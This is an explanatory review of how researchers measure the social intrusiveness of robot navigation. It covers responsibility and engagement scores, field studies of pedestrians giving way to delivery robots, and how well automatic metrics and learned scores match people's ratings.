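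The larger radii also change the result for the woman reading in the hallway. With the body sizes from the six-metre example, a robot that will pass one centimetre from her has no conflict with her. With radii of one metre, the conflict potential is 0.72. If the robot drives straight past, all of the conflict is attributed to time, which means it counts as unresolved.

### Making a conflict worse

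A robot can take responsibility for resolving a conflict that it helped create. Engagement, the robot's share of the increase in conflict, helps show when this happens. Probst and colleagues tested a robot as Alice and another pedestrian, Bob, walked towards it together. When the robot went between them, it took 41 per cent of the responsibility in its conflict with Alice and 25 per cent in its conflict with Bob. It also caused 56 per cent of the increase in conflict with Bob, because it turned towards him to avoid Alice. When it went round both of them on Alice's side, it never came into conflict with Bob.

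Engagement could also correct the HuNavSim result in which a "threatening" person walked up to the robot and the score counted this as the robot's intrusion. When Probst and colleagues had Alice chase the robot, she received 90 per cent of the engagement.

A low engagement score is not enough, however. They also sent three kinds of robot across a ten-metre square with 20 simulated people:

- A robot that ignored everyone had no responsibility and no engagement. People did about 99 per cent of the avoiding in a typical encounter.
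- A short-sighted robot that reacted only within one metre took about 3 per cent of the responsibility and people took 64.
- A robot that used social forces took about 33 per cent of the responsibility, but its engagement rose to 23 per cent because it manoeuvred more.

These are medians, so the shares do not have to add up to 100. On engagement alone, the robot that ignored everyone would win.

A higher responsibility score doesn't always mean better behaviour either. Alice has no duty to avoid a robot coming up behind her, so a score of 0 per cent is fine for her, but the same score would be rude for a robot heading straight at her. Probst and colleagues plan to compare their scores with recordings of people, then ask people what share of responsibility they expect a robot to take. Until then, researchers can use the scores to compare routes through similar situations, but they have no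 basis for setting a pass mark.

### What the person would have done otherwise

Another way to measure intrusion is to compare what people do with what they would have done without the robot. *SACSoN* (Hirose, Shah and colleagues, 2023) turns this comparison into a training objective. The system predicts a pedestrian's path twice, once assuming the robot moves as planned and once assuming it stops where it is. The robot learns to minimise the average squared distance between the two paths, along with its usual navigation losses and a penalty for entering personal space. Because the distances are squared, the penalty for pushing someone sixty centimetres off course is four times the penalty for pushing them thirty.

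The objective uses a stationary robot for comparison, so it misses some intrusions. If the robot has already stopped in a doorway and stays there, both predictions include the same obstruction and the difference is zero. Hirose and colleagues say the comparison could instead be with no robot at all, but they chose a stationary one for simplicity. When several people are nearby, the objective includes only the nearest moving person, so it would ignore a woman standing with a letter whenever someone else walked past.

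To make the predictions, the system needed examples of people reacting to robots. Hirose and colleagues collected 75 hours of them in university buildings, partly with a robot that had learned to approach people. They then tested three policies in fifteen real runs each:

| Policy | Reached goal | Collisions with people | Collisions with objects | Time in personal space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier policy without the social objectives | 80% | 20 | 6 | 85.2 s |
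| Social objectives, data from ordinary driving | 67% | 8 | 11 | 84.9 s |
| Social objectives, data from approaching people | 100% | 1 | 2 | 57.6 s |

The second policy had less than half as many collisions with people as the first, but spent almost exactly as long in their personal space. The best policy cut collisions by 95 per cent and time in personal space by only a third. Fifteen runs are too few for precise percentages, but they are still evidence that a robot can get much better at avoiding contact without improving as much at keeping its distance.

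The 17 people who rated the policies without knowing which was which also preferred the best one. But the table does not include the disturbance that the robot learned to reduce. To show that the robot changed people's paths less, Hirose and colleagues would have needed to compare those paths with similar walks without a moving robot.

That comparison is hard because a person can walk a corridor for the first time only once. *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions of Social Navigation* (2026) describes a related problem. The researchers altered a robot's behaviour in recorded encounters and showed participants the resulting videos. They left the other people's movements unchanged because they could not predict how those people would have responded. The videos can therefore show whether the robot looks better behaved, but not whether anyone would have had to step aside.

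The comparison is much easier in a simulator, because the designer can run the same scene with and without the robot, as Tan and colleagues did to measure delay. The same pair of runs also gives each person's detour, the extra distance they walk when the robot is there. In a crowd, one person's sidestep changes everyone else's path, so the designer needs many pairs of runs to separate the robot's effect from chance.

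Extra distance and delay can both make an intrusion look trivial. A pedestrian who walks six metres and goes around a robot with a one-centimetre gap walks an extra eleven centimetres, the same distance the robot would have added by going around them. At normal walking speed, this takes less than a tenth of a second, even if the robot frightens them. A person standing still has no journey to delay, so the designer would have to record how far they moved from their spot.

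### Who gives way on real pavements

*Perceived Appropriateness*, Zhou's 2025 doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, reports what happened when a robot left people to steer around it. Two observers took turns driving the 50-kilogram robot around a former navy base in Amsterdam at one metre per second. The driver stayed somewhat hidden and steered around objects but not people, stopping only if someone was less than half a metre in front of the robot or if common sense required it.

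In more than thirty hours, the observers recorded 427 conflicts, about one every four minutes. Only 13 required the robot to make an emergency stop because people did not give way. At this rate, a robot working seven hours a day would make people move about a hundred times a day. It would still do very well on a test that measures only contact, even though it showed people no courtesy.

People who were standing still gave way less often. They were involved in only 14 of the conflicts but caused five of the 13 emergency stops. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a robot cannot count on people to move when they are standing and talking or reading, which is also when moving is most likely to interrupt something.

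Most people did not seem upset. In 32 short interviews, the usual descriptions were "strange", "interesting" and "nice", and people mentioned initial discomfort in only five. But when Zhou asked whether the robot should adapt, in 11 of the interviews at least one person said it should. This view was more common on narrow paths, where the robot took up almost half the width. People may therefore give way without complaint and still think the robot should have done more.

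The robot in Amsterdam was instructed not to yield, so it shows what people will put up with rather than how commercial robots behave. For *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, Cheon and Shin (2026) spent a week at each of two sites in Seoul where delivery robots had been working for over a year. They found that people consistently gave way and that the robots rarely did. To ask people to clear the path, the robots used a car horn or a polite recorded voice. In the busier district, where many pedestrians were on the phone and did not look down at the knee-high robots, near-collisions and last-minute dodges were frequent. Cheon and Shin call these findings partial because their paper is mainly about the research method.

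*Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026) uses the term "robot privilege" for the expectation that people will make way for robots. In one of its examples, a robot honked repeatedly at a person handing out leaflets who was absorbed in their phone, but silently went around a barking dog. The robot could evidently make a detour, but it signaled for the person to move.

For *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets* (2024), Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti filmed about twelve hours of delivery robots in Milton Keynes and Northampton, England. They describe how people on the street "granted passage" to the robots. One person interrupted their own journey to press the button at a crossing for a robot. But most people took hardly any notice of the robots. Much of this accommodation was probably as automatic as making room for another pedestrian, so it would be wrong to count every sidestep as a serious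 intrusion.

Sometimes people have to move much further. In *Navigating Shared Space*, Marohn (2025) watched 25 encounters with delivery robots in West Hollywood. Eleven people changed their path, five slowed down or stopped, and nine did not react. Two of the eleven moved more than three metres to the side. On pavements less than two metres wide, the average sideways movement was two metres, which suggests that some people left the pavement. Marohn also reports that people often stepped into the street in crowded areas. With so few encounters, the averages are very uncertain. A person who steps into traffic to avoid a robot is in more danger than one bumped by a slow robot, but only the bump would count as a collision.

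### When there is no room to keep away

Passing close to someone is not always inconsiderate. A person standing in the middle of a corridor 2 metres wide has 70 centimetres on either side. A robot 50 centimetres wide can leave a gap of at most 20 centimetres, even if it touches the wall. If its rules require a gap of 45 centimetres, it cannot pass. If it waits in the middle of the corridor, people coming the other way have only 75 centimetres on each side to get round it.

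Close passing is also normal in dense crowds. In Wojcikiewicz and colleagues' recordings of such crowds, pedestrians gave robots hardly more space than they gave one another. A robot that tried to keep a metre of space there would behave unlike everyone else, and the people behind it would have to walk around it.

Caution does not guarantee fewer collisions either. Hirose and colleagues describe the second policy in their table as conservative, and in one example it got stuck and then hit a pedestrian. The early-yielding robot in Tan and colleagues' simulations also hit pedestrians more often than the robots it was compared with. Both robots may have given way badly, for example by moving into space that someone else needed, so these results do not show that giving way is a mistake in general.

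A robot that always gives way is also easy to exploit. People deliberately blocked the robot in Amsterdam nine times. In five of those cases they moved aside very late, and the observers suspected that they lost interest because the robot did not respond. If children discovered that a hospital cart stopped for anyone, they could keep it in a corridor as long as they liked, and a patient might wait longer for medicine.

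A fair score would therefore depend on the robot's alternatives. Twenty centimetres may be the widest possible gap in the narrow corridor, but in an open hall the robot could leave 45 centimetres by travelling 36 centimetres further. A simulator that stores the floor plan can calculate the widest gap available at each encounter and how much longer the robot would have taken to leave it. It could then penalise a close pass heavily when a wider one would have added half a second, and lightly when the only alternative was to block the corridor. The designer would still have to decide when the robot should wait for the person to finish and when it should ask to get past.

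## Testing robot navigation with people, and how well automatic scores agree

A log of positions can show how close a robot came to someone and whether that person moved, but researchers have to ask people whether they minded. Their methods range from showing people an animation to putting them in a corridor with the robot. The cheaper methods reach more people but give each of them less of the experience of being near a robot.

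### What each kind of test can reveal

Suppose researchers want to know how the woman reading in the hallway would react to a robot that passes a centimetre from her elbow. They would need to find out whether it felt too close, made her uncomfortable, startled her or made her lose her place. They could choose from five methods:

- Top-down animations show the robot and the people as shapes on a floor plan. Viewers can see how small the gap was, but they have to guess how it felt. The robot is in view throughout, so it cannot startle them, and a shape that stands still could be reading or waiting for a lift.
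- First-person videos show what a person in the hallway would see and hear. Viewers can say whether they would feel crowded or mind stopping what they were doing, and a robot can come into view unexpectedly. But they cannot step aside, and the camera decides where they look.
- In keyboard studies, participants steer a simulated person around a home on a screen. They can have a task of their own, so researchers can measure how much time the robot costs them. A robot that comes too close only fills more of the screen.
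- In virtual reality, the robot appears life-size and participants turn their heads to look around, so it can come up behind them. This is probably the best virtual test of personal space and startle, although participants know that nothing can hit them.
- Sharing a room with the robot can reveal all four effects. The robot has real weight, noise and speed, but for the same reason researchers have to limit how suddenly or how closely it approaches.

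Whichever method they choose, researchers learn only about the effects they record or ask about.

### Tidying up with a robot on a screen

In Habitat 3.0's participant study, Puig and colleagues had 30 people use a mouse and keyboard to steer the simulated person, who had to carry two objects to their proper places. Each participant did this ten times alone and ten times with each of two robots. One robot had trained with a single learned partner, and the other with three scripted partners: one that moved the first object, one that moved the second and one that moved both.

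| | Alone | Robot trained with one partner | Robot trained with three partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps to finish | 1,253 | 937 | 1,015 |
| Efficiency relative to working alone | 100% | 134% | 123% |
| Share of objects the robot moved | – | 36% | 44% |
| Episodes with a collision | – | 12% | 13% |

Both robots succeeded in every episode with real people. When Puig and colleagues tested the same two robots with a mixed group of simulated partners, most of them unfamiliar, the robots succeeded in only 51 and 72 per cent of episodes. Real people closed this gap by doing more of the adapting. They guessed what the robot was about to do and changed their own plans or moved out of its way.

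Puig and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated partners do not capture how people behave around a robot. They still argue that automatic tests can indicate which robot will do better with real people, because the tests ranked their two robots in the same order as the trials with people did, on both efficiency and the share of objects moved. This is weak evidence, because with only two robots the order on any one measure would match half the time by chance. The difference in steps between the two robots was also just short of statistical significance.

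The study shows that both robots were useful, but Puig and colleagues don't report asking people whether they were comfortable having the robots around. They recorded collisions, steps, the robot's share of the work and efficiency. The efficiency figure also combines help with hindrance. The first robot saved people 317 steps on average, which could mean that it saved them 400 and added 83 by blocking doorways.

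Efficiency scores can favour a robot that makes less room for people. In a separate test with simulated partners, Puig and colleagues removed the robot's basic movements, such as backing up and turning. The robot then succeeded more often and improved its partners' efficiency more, but it also collided with them far more often. Its efficiency gains came from no longer spending time making way for them.

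Collisions in about one episode in eight would be alarming in a real home, though some may be due to clumsy steering with unfamiliar controls. Puig and colleagues' software can record a session and replay it from any viewpoint, so researchers could use it to count how often people stepped aside. They could also ask people after each episode whether they minded doing so.

### Eleven scores and seventy raters

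Trepella, Martini and colleagues (2025), in *Metrics vs Surveys*, compared automatic scores with people's opinions. They drove a small wheeled robot past one to three people in a laboratory. They tested eight scenarios, including passing in a corridor, overtaking and a blind turn, and ran each three times with different robot settings.

Seventy people watched top-down animations made from the 24 recordings. They scored each run from 1 to 5 on how unobtrusive, friendly and smooth the robot was, and on how well it planned ahead to avoid people.

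For the same runs, Trepella and colleagues calculated eleven scores: time to the goal, path length, total turning, average speed, social work in total and per second, average distance to the nearest person, and the share of time in each of Hall's four zones. They then compared the scores with the ratings in three steps:

1. A clustering program sorted the 24 runs into two groups, so that the runs in each group had similar ratings.
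2. The program sorted the runs again, this time using only the automatic scores.
3. The adjusted Rand index measured how well the two groupings matched. It considers every pair of runs, 276 in all, and checks whether both groupings put the pair together or both split it. It then corrects for matches expected by chance, so 1 means identical groupings and 0 means chance.

With all eleven scores, the index was −0.04, so how the scores grouped the runs did not help predict how people's ratings grouped them.

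Part of the mismatch may come from how Trepella and colleagues scaled the numbers. For each automatic score, the best of the three runs in a scenario got 1 and the other two got less. They did not rescale people's ratings this way. If people disliked all three runs in the blind turn, all three would have low ratings, but the least bad one could still get 1 on most automatic scores.

Trepella and colleagues then tried all 2,047 combinations of the eleven scores. The best combination contained average speed, social work per second, distance to the nearest person, and time in the intimate and personal zones. Its index was 0.54. If the raters' two groups had twelve runs each, grouping the runs by these scores would put about three of the 24 in the wrong group.

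However, the combination was the best of 2,047 on the same 24 runs. If someone sorted the runs by tossing a coin for each one, and did this 2,047 times, the chance of getting at least one grouping with three or fewer mistakes would be about 43 per cent. The real combinations overlap heavily, so they offered fewer separate chances of a lucky match, but 0.54 is still probably too optimistic for new runs. A fairer test would choose the combination using some of the scenarios and try it on the rest.

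Trepella and colleagues also compared each score with each rating. Time in the intimate zone and distance to the nearest person were most closely related to the ratings. Distance measures in general were related to unobtrusiveness, friendliness and foresight, which supports using distance for a first check.

Total turning was supposed to indicate smoothness, but time to the goal was the only automatic score that tracked the smoothness ratings. Social work did not clearly track any of the four ratings, although social work per second is part of the best combination of scores. It may help predict the ratings when combined with distance and speed, or it may have fitted these 24 runs by chance.

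The raters were consistent enough to tell the three runs of each scenario apart. This shows they saw real differences in the animations, but the people who had walked past the robot might not have agreed with them. "Unobtrusive" meant that people would not notice the robot, which is hard to judge in an overhead view that always shows the robot. Trepella and colleagues acknowledge that an animation leaves out the psychological effect of sharing a space with a robot.

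### Asking the people in the room

Four of the same researchers later asked the questions of people who had been near the robot. In *RESONATE*, Trepella, Ostuni and colleagues (2026) had 30 volunteers walk around a laboratory with the same model of robot. The volunteers wore reflective markers on frames around their necks so that cameras could track them to within millimetres.

The researchers tested eight robot controllers in eight scenarios, five times each, for 320 runs. Two of the controllers were ORCA and the social force model. The other six were versions of two general planners, the dynamic window approach and MPPI. MPPI tries out many possible movements over the next few seconds and blends the best ones. Each planner had one version without a social rule, one that penalized positions near people, and one that penalized social work.

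The robot reached its goal without a collision in 278 runs and hit a person in only seven. Most of the other failures were runs in which it took longer than a minute. The volunteers rated its safety, friendliness, naturalness and foresight from 1 to 5. Safety covered near-collisions and entering personal space as well as collisions. These are some of the results from the scenario in which one person met the robot head-on in a hallway:

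| Controller | Runs completed | Average gap to the person | Safety rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic window, no social rule | 100% | 1.87 m | 1.4 |
| Dynamic window, penalty on social work | 100% | 1.88 m | 2.8 |
| MPPI, no social rule | 100% | 2.24 m | 3.6 |
| MPPI, penalty on social work | 100% | 2.30 m | 4.0 |
| ORCA | 60% | 2.22 m | 3.2 |

The dynamic window robot completed every run, yet people rated it less safe than the ORCA robot, which failed two of its five. Adding a penalty on social work doubled the dynamic window robot's safety rating but changed its average distance from people by only a centimetre. Neither success nor average distance can explain the differences in ratings. Only one person met the robot in each run, so each rating in the table averages about five answers and could easily change with different volunteers.

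Trepella and colleagues report that average distance and perceived safety were strongly correlated in this scenario and in one where two people crossed the robot's path from the same side. The correlations calculated from their published averages for the eight controllers are 0.67 and 0.88 for these two scenarios, where 1 is a perfect correlation. They are 0.07 for a mixed scenario with three people and −0.55 for one where two people crossed from opposite sides.

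In that last scenario, MPPI with an added penalty around people kept the largest average gap (0.94 metres) but had the lowest safety rating (1.9), while ORCA kept the smallest gap (0.64 metres) and had the second-highest rating (3.7). With only eight controllers, chance alone could produce most of these correlations. Still, the results don't support the idea that one distance score works equally well in every situation.

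The clearest result comes from a narrow turn, where a person came round a blind corner towards the robot. The dynamic window robot with a penalty on social work kept the largest average distance from the person of all eight robots, 0.83 metres, partly because it stopped in the middle of the turn when the person appeared. It completed only one run in five, and everyone gave it the lowest possible rating for naturalness.

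MPPI without a social rule had an average gap of only 0.50 metres and failed two of its five runs, but it had the highest overall rating. The difference in naturalness between these two robots remained significant after the researchers corrected for all their rating comparisons. People evidently dislike a robot that freezes in their way, even if it keeps its distance. No other scenario produced a significant difference in any rating.

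Social work was again not consistently related to the ratings across all the controllers. But among the versions of the same planner, the one that penalized social work had the lowest social work and the highest or joint-highest friendliness in the two scenarios the researchers examined closely. Social work may therefore be more useful for improving a given controller than for comparing different kinds of robot.

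Although the volunteers shared a room with the robot, the test provides little evidence about two of the four intrusions, because none of the questions concerned startle and most volunteers had no activity to interrupt except walking. The volunteers were 27 years old on average, most had some familiarity with robots, and the robot never drove faster than 0.6 metres per second. An older patient in a hospital corridor might react differently to the same movements.

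The researchers have published the recorded paths and ratings from all 320 runs. Someone could animate these paths, show them to new raters, and compare their answers with those of the people who were there. This would test how much an animation leaves out, without running the robot again.

### Scores that learn from ratings

If no simple formula matches people's opinions, a developer can train a model to predict them. SEAN Together, a collection of ratings from virtual reality, is one source of data. According to *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions of Social Navigation*, 60 people followed a robot through a simulated warehouse. The simulation paused at random moments so they could rate how competent the robot was at navigating, how clear its intentions were and how surprising its behaviour was. The collection has 2,964 samples, each with the eight seconds of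 movement before a pause.

These participants were the robot's users and wanted it to take them somewhere. A bystander might judge the same movement very differently. A robot that heads briskly for its goal may seem competent to the person following it but rude to someone whose path it crosses.

*A Causal Approach* uses the competence ratings to build a learned score:

1. The model sorts the robot's movement into typical patterns: ten for how its distance to the goal changes and eleven for how it turns towards or away from the goal.
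2. It adds the direction in which the robot first faced and the total amount it turned, each in four ranges. This makes 1,760 possible combinations.
3. For each combination, it estimates from the samples how likely people are to rate the robot as competent, meaning 4 or 5 out of 5.
4. If that probability is too low, a search looks for the smallest change in movement that raises it above 90 per cent.

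The model correctly predicted whether a new participant's rating was high or low 83.5 per cent of the time. An earlier model that used more information, including facial expressions, was right 81.4 per cent of the time. This is a good result for such a simple model, especially since there were fewer than two samples per combination on average.

In an online test of the search, 80 people watched top-down videos and rated how competent the robot would seem to the person following it. When the model had correctly predicted a low rating, the average rating rose from 1.96 for the original movement to 3.59 for the altered one. When the prediction was wrong, the average still rose from 2.69 to 3.42.

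To keep the model manageable, the researchers left out walls and pedestrians, so a robot that drives between two people talking gets the same score as one that makes the same movement in an empty hall. They also left out the surprise ratings, because a surprise can be good or bad. They suggest asking in future whether a surprise was pleasant, which would make the ratings more useful for studying startle.

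Liang, Mitrevski and colleagues (2026), in *Can Causal Models Enhance Robot Navigation?*, put this model on a real robot without retraining it. The robot used its ordinary navigation software until its predicted probability of seeming competent fell below 50 per cent. The model then chose the robot's speed and turning for one second before the robot checked the prediction again.

On routes where people passed or blocked the robot, average path efficiency rose from 0.87 to 0.97 and the robot spent less time standing still. Around corners it stopped much less, but its path efficiency fell from 0.97 to 0.88. On straight routes the model made things slightly worse. The model also sometimes steered the robot close to or straight towards a wall, because it doesn't represent walls.

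Liang and colleagues also report that predicted competence rose on the harder routes. This is weaker evidence of improvement, because the robot was choosing its movements to raise that score. As a separate check, the researchers labelled 57 short stretches of movement. The model's predictions agreed very well with their labels, at 0.88 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Because the researchers did the labelling, this does not show that other people would see the robot as competent.

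The predictions correlated at −0.84 with the share of time the robot stood still and at 0.80 with the share of time it moved closer to its goal. In these tests, "competence" was therefore nearly the same as steady progress. That may suit a guide in a warehouse, but a robot that stops to let someone carry a hot pan across a kitchen could lose points for it. Training a policy on this score could discourage it from stopping in such cases.

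### How a robot can exploit a learned score

Any learned score makes mistakes, and a policy that maximises the score will tend to choose moves it overrates. Suppose the comfort of a robot's possible moves has a standard deviation of half a point, and the score's errors have the same standard deviation. On average, the highest-scoring of 100 such moves will appear about 1.8 points better than the average move but will actually be only about 0.9 points better, with error making up the difference.

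The robot still improves in this example because the errors are random and no larger than the real differences. The result can be much worse if the errors follow a pattern. Suppose none of the raters saw a robot pass close behind someone at high speed, and this movement happens to get a high score. A policy in training may try it by accident, get the high score and learn to do it every time. A model that predicts ratings accurately for ordinary movements can therefore be a poor reward, because training may lead the robot to movements that nobody rated.

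Developers can limit the problem in several ways. The search in *A Causal Approach* accepts only combinations that appear more than five times in the training data, which rules out movements the model was barely trained on. Liang and colleagues propose letting their model take control only when the robot has enough free space around it. Separate penalties for collisions and close passes would also help if they were too large for the learned score to offset. The most direct remedy is to show people what the trained robot does, collect new ratings and retrain the model on them.

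### Whether results carry over from the screen to the room

Virtual tests are useful only if they predict what happens when people meet a real robot. In *VID2REAL HRI*, Hauser, Chan and colleagues (2024) checked whether first-person videos do this. The videos show a four-legged robot that needs someone to open a door. The robot either waits silently, looks at the person and then at the door, asks for help aloud, or both looks and asks.

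The 385 online participants saw all four versions. They rated the robot's social intelligence and how closely the person opening the door in the video acted as they would have done themselves. The second rating averaged 3.37 out of 5 for the silent robot, 3.70 for the one that looked, 4.28 for the one that spoke and 4.38 for the one that did both.

Hauser and colleagues then repeated the test with a real robot, 26 people and two of the four versions, and report that the result confirmed the online findings. They had used the online data to calculate beforehand that 22 people would be enough. This is a sensible use of video, because recruiting another hundred people online is easier than bringing them to a doorway one at a time.

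The replication covers only one comparison, between two obviously different versions, so it does not show that video viewers could tell passing at 0.8 metres from passing at 1.0. Hauser and colleagues also studied willingness to help, which is not the same as being happy to be interrupted. Someone hurrying to a lecture may open the door for a robot that asks politely and still wish it hadn't asked.

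*Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (Dallas, Getachew and colleagues, 2026) compared a real setting with an on-screen copy of it. The 28 participants guarded computer servers in two buildings with the help of patrol robots. Half walked around the real buildings and half moved through the copy, which had the same floor plans, robot routes and robot speeds. The researchers also measured each person's walking speed and used it in the simulation.

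Despite this careful matching, the workload differed significantly between the two groups. Interviews also showed that the groups used different strategies, had different ideas of how the robots worked and trusted them in different ways. The participants were the robots' teammates and often in a different building from them, so these results do not show how people react when a robot passes. But they suggest that even an accurate copy of a building may not lead people to behave as they would in the real one.

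Dallas and colleagues review earlier experiments that are more relevant to personal space. Li and colleagues found that people let a robot come closer in reality than in virtual reality. A minimum distance measured in virtual reality might therefore make a real robot take wider detours than people need. In an experiment by Plomin and colleagues, the distances people kept in the different settings became more alike over time, so letting participants get used to the virtual robot before taking measurements may help.

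Weistroffer and colleagues compared real and virtual assembly lines and found that people felt a greater need to adapt their behaviour to the robot on the real one. If the same is true in corridors and kitchens, a virtual test would underestimate how often people step aside or wait for a robot. A robot that relied on people to do this would seem less of a burden in simulation than it would be in a home.
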